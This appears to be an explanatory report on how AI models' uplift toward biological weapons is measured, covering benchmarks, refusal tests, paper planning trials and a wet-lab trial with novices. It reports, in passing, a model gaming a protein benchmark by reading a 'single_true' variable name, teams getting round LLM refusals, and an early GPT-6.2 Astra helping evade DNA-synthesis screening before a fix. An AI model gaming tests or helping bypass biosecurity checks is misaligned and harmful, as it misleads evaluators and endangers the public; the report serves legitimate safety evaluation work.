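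For *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, the laboratory-software company Benchling took its questions from changes that scientists had made to get protocols to work. Anthropic's Opus 5 came first with 59.2%. The models often gave advice that sounded sensible but missed how experiments behave in practice. *K-Bench* (2026), which builds on a similar idea, notes that using real work has a drawback, because the questions no longer have a single clear answer to mark against.

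Another response is to use unpublished results. A model cannot have memorised them, and the experiment supplies the answer. In one of OpenAI's new tests, the model receives measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein and has to predict the rest. In another, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, it estimates whether each of 21 private experiments supported a given hypothesis. Such tests still need specialists, mainly to run the experiments.

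These newer tests concern a different danger. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that Anthropic already accepts that its models can help novices, so its assessment now focuses on whether they could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. OpenAI similarly assesses whether a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Astra fell below the threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses for this, and the company concluded that the model did not need its highest level of biology safeguards.

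The old inference from a low score is therefore back in use, but with a weaker standard for what counts as low. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, where 1 would be perfect prediction and the threshold is 0.60. That threshold came from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so it is based on opinions about what would be worrying, whereas the VCT baseline is based on how virologists actually performed. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and admits that setting them is difficult.

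### Why running a test is the easy part

Anyone with access to a model and some programming skill can run a published benchmark. The questions, answer key and marking software come as files, and the output is a percentage. Krishna and colleagues ran WMDP, ProtocolQA, BioLP-Bench and the VCT as an automated suite for Amazon, and an engineer with no knowledge of biology could repeat most of that work.

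Choosing the tests requires knowing which skill a score represents. Krishna and colleagues describe BioLP-bench as a test of long-answer plan generation, while LLM Stats describes it as a test of finding and correcting mistakes. Someone might be good at spotting an error in another person's procedure but poor at writing a procedure from scratch, so the same score would support different conclusions about risk depending on which description is right.

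Interpreting scores also takes a biologist. Astra beats the specialist baseline on three of OpenAI's tests, when refusals count as correct, but falls short on ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA should be easier than TroubleshootingBench, because OpenAI describes its errors as "egregious" and its protocols as common, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols and some subtle errors. Perhaps the model has a real weakness on ProtocolQA's material, the 19 scientists who supplied the baseline were unusually good, or the marking rejects workable fixes that are missing from the answer key. A biologist could investigate by reading the 60 or so answers that earned no mark.

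The same kind of reading would settle whether TroubleshootingBench is nearly saturated. Astra's plain score on it is only 48%. If models can't score much higher, many of the remaining questions presumably have wrong answer keys or more than one defensible answer, and specialists should repair them. But if those questions are sound and just difficult, the test can still measure progress, and OpenAI would be retiring it too soon.

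Some faults can be found without knowing any biology. In one OpenAI test, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Staff who read the transcripts saw that some versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable name containing "single_true". OpenAI decided to retire the test partly for this reason. SecureBio has also revised the VCT to make it more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts do not explain most of its lead over virologists.

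Automated marking adds errors, and how many depends on the answer format. A computer marks multiple-choice answers exactly. For some of the DNA-design tasks in *LABBench2*, Laurent and colleagues wrote software that simulates the reaction to check whether a design would work, so any correct design can earn the mark. An AI judge usually marks free-text answers and may overrate them, as the judge tested by Jin and colleagues did. If the judge overrates a model's fluent prose more than a scientist's hurried note, the model could appear to outperform the experts before it does.

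A detailed rubric makes it less likely that a fluent answer with a disqualifying mistake will score well. The rubric for World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare biological knowledge, lists what an answer must contain and what it must not. Developers often don't publish the details outsiders would need to check such marking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared company reports with a proposed reporting standard. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to the ProtocolQA benchmark, some only in part.

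### Specialists who question the model themselves

A benchmark contains only the questions that someone thought of in advance. In an open-ended examination, specialists talk to the model about their own fields and follow up on anything that looks wrong, surprising or dangerous. SecureBio did this for OpenAI several times in 2026, alongside its question sets. SecureBio chooses its own methods. It sometimes asks developers to cover the costs of an assessment, but it refuses funding that depends on the results.

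SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both what the model knows and what it refuses to answer. Sol outscored every human specialist on all four knowledge tests, including World-Class Biology, where it scored 68%. After the model's limited release in June, SecureBio tested its refusals with a benchmark called BioTIER. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It responded appropriately to 99% of the safe prompts, meaning it answered when it should have, but BioTIER does not measure whether those answers were scientifically correct.

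The 66% was also measured at a single point in time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, long after any pre-release test would have ended.

Refusal counts are hard to interpret without reading the replies, as SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 showed. The model sometimes declined a protein-design task but then named a suitable tool for it. On several tasks it scored higher than its refusal rate should have allowed. A program that searches for refusal phrases would record these replies as safe, and a reader who didn't know the field would have trouble recognising the useful part.

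For the open-ended part of the GPT-5.5 assessment, three scientists with PhDs spent about 22 hours in conversation with two versions of the model. They had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, in fields from viral evolution to gut microbiology. In one test, the model was given the samples and aim of a study and proposed a series of experiments. These largely matched the real follow-up study, which was still unpublished and so unavailable to question writers. The model then correctly interpreted two figures from that study.

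The scientists also caught the model misreading a published paper. The model repeated its false conclusion when they asked further questions, and gave it up only when they pointed out the error. This matters for novice uplift, because a beginner who could not spot the mistake would have no reason to challenge it. A benchmark would have recorded one wrong answer, but not that the model kept repeating it under questioning.

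Refusals limited what the three scientists could learn, especially in virology, in which two of them specialised. SecureBio's biologists therefore tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals or outside filters. They found its answers concise and refined in highly technical conversations, and judged that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. They also found that it lacked judgement and perspective, which the knowledge scores had not shown, so a person still had to steer it. Without the filters, it occasionally gave potentially hazardous analysis that they had not asked for. No control group attempted the same tasks without the model, so these informed impressions are better evidence of how the model behaves than of how much it helps.

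SecureBio gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and tested whether it would help someone get past the safety checks that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version refused only 2% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that this help could still apply to dangerous sequences. SecureBio reported the problem, and before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

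## Planning trials on paper with novices and experts

A planning trial is an uplift trial done on paper. Participants answer questions or write a plan, some with a model's help and some without, and specialists mark the results, ideally without knowing who had help. The group without a model provides a comparison that benchmarks and conversations with specialists lack. Because nobody handles microbes, the tasks can also resemble real weapons work much more closely than a safe laboratory exercise could.

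The 2024 trials found little or no uplift. Later trials have found a good deal of uplift among both novices and biologists with PhDs, although the specialists who graded Anthropic's latest published trials still found serious errors in every plan.

### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a role-playing exercise at RAND, a US policy research organisation. Teams of three played attackers in four fictional scenarios, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew LLMs, so these were not novice teams.

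Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days to hear each other's reasons, and then scored again. RAND combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its viability score is 2.37, whereas the ordinary average would be about 2.9. The lower score is a better measure because good logistics cannot make up for bad biology.

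Teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The estimate is very imprecise because only four teams worked without a model. The 95% interval, based on the twelve published scores, runs from a loss of 1.2 points with an LLM to a gain of 0.8. No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" range began.

A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM. RAND added a team skilled at getting past LLM safeguards, and it earned the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of that success to diligent reading of the scientific literature. The score is inflated compared with the others, because only four specialists marked the plan and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two other added teams,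 with little experience of either biology or LLMs, came last and third from last even though they had an LLM. One of the LLMs refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with individuals. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single recipe. A virologist scored the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed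 the scores.

On a ten-point scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, but that result depends on how strictly OpenAI tested them. When researchers make many comparisons, some will appear significant by chance, so OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there could be as many as 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

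The correction reduces the risk of false alarms, but OpenAI thought that missing a real danger would probably be worse. With 25 people per group, the trial was too small to settle whether GPT-4 helped, so its "not significant" result is poor evidence that GPT-4 gave no help.

The two groups used different models, so their results don't establish that experts gain more from a model than students do. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or an error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

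Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both designs were too limited for anyone to treat the findings as conclusive. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old. In 2025, RAND itself published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which had a very different message.

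### Novices who outscored specialists

Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, ran a much more demanding trial with models from 2025. They published it in February 2026 as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Participants answered questions from eight sets of biology tests and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest task. Those in the assisted condition could use several companies' models together, as an attacker could, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

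The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so the two are not the same. They estimate that unaided novices got about 5% of answers right, which is odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, and turning that back into a percentage gives:

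0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%

The paper's own estimate is just over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a very large effect.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. The test's all-or-nothing marking widens the gap. On a question with six statements, these scores correspond to getting about 61% and 81% of individual statements right, compared with 50% by guessing.

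Specialists had taken four of the tests using only the internet, and the assisted novices beat them on three. On the virology test, the specialists scored 22.2%. On a test of practical work with human pathogens, the assisted novices scored 41.3% and the specialists 31.0%. The specialists scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% against the assisted novices' 25.3%. But the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Part of the assisted novices' advantage could come from the extra time, although unaided novices had the same time and still scored far lower.

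The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly double the score of novices who used them. Most participants (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and the researchers suspect that people sometimes rejected correct ones because they trusted the models too little. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. But some participants had found those questions posted online, so this is weak evidence that a person improves on the model's score.

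A trial like this measures how much help people can currently get from a model, which may be much less than the model could provide. Novices could improve their scores just by learning when to copy the model's answer.

Assisted novices did no better than controls on one task, a long exercise in virus design. They scored 53.4% and the controls 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. They think this removed much of what a model could contribute, because participants could read the paper instead of searching the literature. That explanation is plausible, but the organisers also left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

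Most of the evidence comes from ten participants, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, who took all six of the written and multiple-choice tests. Over two months they alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results could be compared with their own. This controls for differences in ability, but anything they learned from a model on one question could help them on a later question without one, which would make the measured uplift too small. The other 47 participants could program and had studied science or engineering, and they typically did one coding task each. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so people who were novices in biology were not necessarily novices in using AI.

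The finding about safeguards is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. But the researchers got this figure by having a language model read the participants' written comments, and it found no mention of such difficulty in 89.6% of cases. That would include someone who hit a refusal, switched to another model and forgot about it. About a quarter of the assisted participants did mention a refusal at least once.

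### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

In Anthropic's earlier planning trials, which it used in its release decisions, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used a version of Claude without safeguards, and others had only basic internet resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) records that Anthropic hired the participants through the recruitment firms SepalAI and Mercor, and that the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute credited none of the six other companies it assessed with such a trial, although OpenAI had run its own in 2024. The uplift Anthropic measured was one reason it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

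Anthropic then tested participants with more training. For Opus 4.5, and later for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it asked PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus, based on published work. They had 16 hours, spread over three or four days. Markers used a 96-point rubric that listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants with Mythos Preview used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse requests.

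| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Critical failures, average out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview earned 64% of the marks on average, against 37% for six biologists with only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better. The ratio of the two scores is about 1.7, lower than the ratio of about 1.97 that Anthropic found for Opus 4.5, even though protocols written with Opus 4.5 contained more fatal errors than those written with Mythos Preview. Each trial had its own small control group, of 11 people for Opus 4.5 and six for Mythos Preview, and a weak control group makes any model look more helpful. The quality of the protocols is a better basis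 for comparing models, though it also fluctuates. Users of Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four.

Participants with Mythos Preview earned nearly two-thirds of the marks, but none produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as notable. It could not have learned how far the protocols fell short from marks alone, because a procedure that would certainly fail can still earn a respectable total when points are added up.

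The model working alone did about as well as a typical biologist using it. Five runs are too few to be sure, but this matches the novices' results and suggests that general training in biology helped little with this task once the model was available.

In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside specialists judged how much the model had helped and whether each plan would succeed, and no plan rated highly on both. The specialists noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes developed it in detail without objecting. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the trial's measure of uplift is the specialists' impression of how much the model contributed.

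In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists in virology, related fields and weapons defence worked with the model. They rated its help from 0, no better than a textbook, to 4, equal to a world-leading expert. The median was 2, which meant that it saved a specialist meaningful time. Two gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Most of the specialists could work with the model towards a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps, which the PhD biologists could not do. But Anthropic believes specialists can reach credible plans without a model, so their success with one does not show how much it added.

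Anthropic has judged its later models to be closer to CB-2, its upper threshold, which is for models that could replace rare experts. Mythos Preview did not seem to be at that level. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 also fell short, but found the judgement much less clear. It concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, it wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

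Such close calls depend heavily on small groups of people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that most of the case rests on evaluations by people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With groups this small, replacing one expert could change the result. By comparison, Amazon's study with Nemesys Insights had nearly 800 participants.

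### Which kind of uplift matters more

Trials with novices help estimate how many people could make a known weapon. Among trained biologists, uplift could mean that a capable group works faster, or that it can do something only a handful of specialists could do before. Anthropic chose PhD biologists without weapons experience to test the second possibility, that the model could raise them towards the level of a top research team.

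Much of the public concern has been about novices. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next models might make biological weapons easier to develop, Fortune (2025) reported that the danger was greatest with users who had little or no scientific training. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that novices are the wrong group to watch. According to the post, experts know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so they will benefit from a new capability long before novices do. If companies wait until novices succeed in a trial, experts will already have had dangerous help for some time.

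The author also points to past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. A senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Mouton and colleagues say Aum's biological efforts failed because the cult poorly understood the bacterium it used. A model might fill that sort of specific gap in an educated person's knowledge.

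A reader of the post replied with a rough calculation. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with a PhD in biology. Novices would outnumber experts by 1,500 to one. The risk that a model adds in each group is then:

added risk = number of would-be attackers × rise in each one's chance of success

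If a model raises a PhD biologist's chance of success from 5% to 15%, and 0.2 attempts by such biologists are expected, the model adds 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02, expected successful attacks. With 300 novices, it would add the same risk by raising each one's chance of success by only 0.02 ÷ 300, or about 1 in 15,000.

No trial with a few hundred people could detect a rise that small, so if the numbers argument is right, a finding of no uplift among novices can never be very reassuring. But the argument holds only if the rise is greater than zero. If some step requires skill that a novice cannot learn from a screen, the rise may be zero, and multiplying it by 300 still gives zero. The argument also assumes that every success is equally deadly, whereas the post's author expects an expert's attempt to do much more damage.

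The evidence that experts gain first is mixed. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students in 2024, but the experts had a more compliant model. The February 2026 trial found a very large gain among novices. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, although one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. On written tasks, then, novices may gain the most while experts still produce better plans. Whether a plan is good enough to be dangerous depends on its final quality, not on how much the person improved.

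Forecasters seem to think that novice uplift matters, though less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift among novices, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. That would make sense if much of the danger comes from people who are not novices, or if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

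The case for new trials is stronger with experts than with novices. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their leading models as able to help people with little training make known weapons, so another paper trial with novices would change few of their decisions. Whether a model can substitute for rare specialists is still a close judgment, and the evidence comes from groups of about ten people.

Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A researcher three years past a PhD and the head of a virology laboratory may both count as experts, and in a small trial the luck of who lands in which group could swamp the effect of the model. The author of the forum post suggests a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a similar task without it, and half of them start with the model. Each person is then compared with themselves. For the same precision, the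 number of people needed compared with an ordinary two-group trial is:

people in crossover ÷ people in two-group trial = (1 − ρ) ÷ 2

Here ρ is the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks. If it is 0.6, the ratio is 0.2, and the design needs 20 experts instead of 100. This works only if the two tasks are equally hard and what people learn from the model on the first does not help them on the second. Specialists would have to write and test the matched tasks, which would use up some of the expert time saved.

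### What a marked plan cannot show

Marks for a plan partly measure how much its author wrote down. OpenAI suspected that this explained some of the gain in completeness, because a model lists every detail, while a person searching the web may find a detail and not record it. In the February 2026 trial, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Markers familiar with model-written text could therefore guess which plans had help.

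Markers also have to make assumptions about the person who will carry out the plan. Anthropic's rubric treats a critical failure as final, which is correct for someone who follows the protocol exactly. But a competent biologist whose cells died might find the bad step and fix it, perhaps by asking the same model. Planning trials don't measure this help with troubleshooting, because participants never reach the point where something goes wrong.

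Someone with a perfect plan can still fail to carry it out. Suppose a beginner and a practised worker follow the same flawless protocol, which has 12 manual steps. If the beginner performs each step properly 80% of the time, the chance of completing all of them in one attempt is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If the practised worker succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the chance is 54%. Anthropic accepts that a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even if a protocol earned full marks, because the procedure in its trial is difficult for experts too.

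A beginner may also not know which parts of the plan to doubt. When participants in the February 2026 trial said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without them. A mistake that would lose a mark in a test can waste weeks in a laboratory, and someone certain of the faulty step will look for the problem elsewhere.

The same generation of models that more than tripled novices' accuracy on written questions produced no such gain in practical work. Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of novices with LLMs completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. OpenAI suggested a possible reason in 2024. Its staff were surprised by how easily participants found dangerous information online without a model. Since biological attacks remain rare despite this, they concluded that attackers are more likely to be held back by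 a lack of laboratory access or of expertise in fields such as virology. If so, a model could make someone much better at planning an attack while bringing them hardly any closer to a weapon.

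## Trials in a physical laboratory

A trial in a wet lab tests for a physical result, such as whether the cells are alive or the DNA has the right sequence, instead of relying on a grader's opinion of a plan. Such trials are rare. Hong and colleagues, who ran the largest so far, describe the earlier ones as short or limited to ten or fewer people.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a 2025 trial in which researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested ten colleagues who had never worked in a wet lab. Participants had to get *E. coli* bacteria to take up a ring of DNA and then produce proinsulin, the harmless substance from which the body makes insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet without AI tools. The work took three days, each day's stage depended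 on the one before, and everyone could make two attempts.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with o1 and two without it. Even the first-attempt gap is weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group 26% of the time.

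The pilot was more useful for the practical problems it exposed. When participants got stuck, a specialist helped them continue. This let the researchers watch everyone attempt most of the work, but it also helped the control group finish, which could hide uplift. The task was also too easy, since most of the control group completed it.

In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear them, and they found it distracting. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

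The Los Alamos team recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, divided into segments so that someone who fails one can still try the next. Because finding such a task would take many trial runs, the team suggests making an ordinary task harder, for instance by mislabelling samples or leaving out ingredients, to see whether a model helps people work out what is wrong. But if a task is so hard that hardly anyone finishes it even with a model, researchers learn little from counting finishers, as happened in the much larger trial that followed.

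### How Active Site ran its trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The laboratory was rated biosafety level 2 (BSL-2), the usual standard for work with human cells and moderately hazardous microbes.

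The participants were beginners in laboratory work, but not typical members of the public. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

All participants received four hours of training in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to a group. The assisted group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content. The control group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube. They could read online forums but not post on them, and firewalls blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging.

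There were five proxy tasks. Participants began by diluting a food dye accurately. Three core tasks followed:

- **Cell culture:** keeping human cells alive through three transfers.
- **Molecular cloning:** assembling pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA.
- **Virus production:** making a harmless virus that carries a gene for a green glow.

In the fifth task, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, the tasks resemble the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used unrelated, low-risk materials so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

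Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as time allowed.

The people who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the analysis collected them. Staff mixed samples from both groups before testing. Instruments counted living cells, read DNA sequences and measured the amount of virus, so the results depended far less on judgement than scores in a planning trial do.

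Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, and registered the detailed statistical plan after it had started but before they learned who was in which group. Without registration, a team with five tasks and dozens of measurements could choose whichever comparison looked best. The team did change some rules. On the second day it relaxed the standard for moving on from the dye task, because so few people had met it. After the trial it cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure, to match what its own staff could make from the small quantities of DNA supplied. The team was still blind to the groups when it made this change, so it could not have chosen the new figure to favour one of them.

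### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 people without them.

| Task | With models (77) | Internet only (76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye dilution | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
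| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The assisted group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and assisted participants also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% for the assisted group and 62.5% for the other, a significant difference (p = 0.025). That result calls for some caution because the team made several comparisons without correcting for their number and tested only for improvement, which makes significance easier to reach than testing for a difference in either direction.

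Hong and colleagues also measured how far each person got. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the assisted group than of the other group completed every step except the last one in molecular cloning. The results for these steps depend on one another, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few people who start well can therefore change which group leads on a whole series of steps. Under a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that LLMs helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

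The researchers then pooled all five tasks in one analysis, which treats the tasks as related and accounts for some people being better at all of them. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

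Although fewer assisted people finished the core sequence, its pooled figure is above 1 because the analysis also uses their better results in other parts of the trial. This is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. Both intervals also extend below 1, so the models may have made people less successful.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

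Nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence. If two more assisted participants had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the main result would have been a small gain.

The designers, who had assumed completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, had not planned for numbers like these. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting that difference and tested only for improvement, so the number of people needed in each group was roughly:

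n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) ÷ (0.404 − 0.188)² ≈ 72

That is close to the figure of about 75 that Hong and colleagues calculated, and they recruited enough people to meet it, so the trial was the right size for the effect they expected. But only 6.6% of controls finished, and at that rate the same formula gives about 345 people per group to detect a doubling. The researchers calculated that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 6.6% to about 12% if models had produced one.

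The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, so the result still rules out a gain as large as the 21.6 points the designers had assumed. Even the top of the interval is below the 10-point threshold for material uplift in Amazon's study with Nemesys Insights, although that study applied the threshold to specialists' opinions of written plans.

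The possible effect looks much larger as a ratio, because the same result is consistent with models having multiplied the success rate by as much as 2.6. The trial is therefore less reassuring if there are many would-be attackers.

### Forecasts that missed

The designers expected models to help most with molecular cloning, where they assumed success rates of 85.5% with models and 58.5% without, and least with cell culture, where they assumed 58% and 53%. Instead, models made the biggest difference, in percentage points, in cell culture, the task that seemed to depend most on tacit knowledge. In molecular cloning, which had the most desk work, the assisted group did slightly worse than the unassisted group.

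Other people's forecasts were also too high. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core sequence.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
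| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. A plausible explanation is that people who have done a procedure for years forget how many ways there are to get it wrong. The gap between them and the other forecasters could also be partly chance, since there were only 17 virologists.

The virologists misjudged how well novices would do more than how much models would help them. The ratio of their two medians is 1.33, almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double the success rate. Specialists' marks may therefore be more reliable for comparing two groups than for estimating how often either would succeed. This affects planning trials, in which specialists estimate a plan's chance of success without seeing a beginner try it.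 If they overrate assisted and unassisted plans by the same proportion, the ratio is still correct, but the gap in percentage points is too large, which makes the danger look greater than it is.

The forecasters changed their view of the overall danger only slightly when they learned the results. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of assisted novices would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, because people who have just overestimated something tend to keep their next estimates close to the actual result, and the Institute notes that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters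 expected.

### The specialists a laboratory trial needs

Specialists in a planning trial spend most of their time marking. Active Site used instruments for much of the marking, so its specialists spent their time on other tasks.

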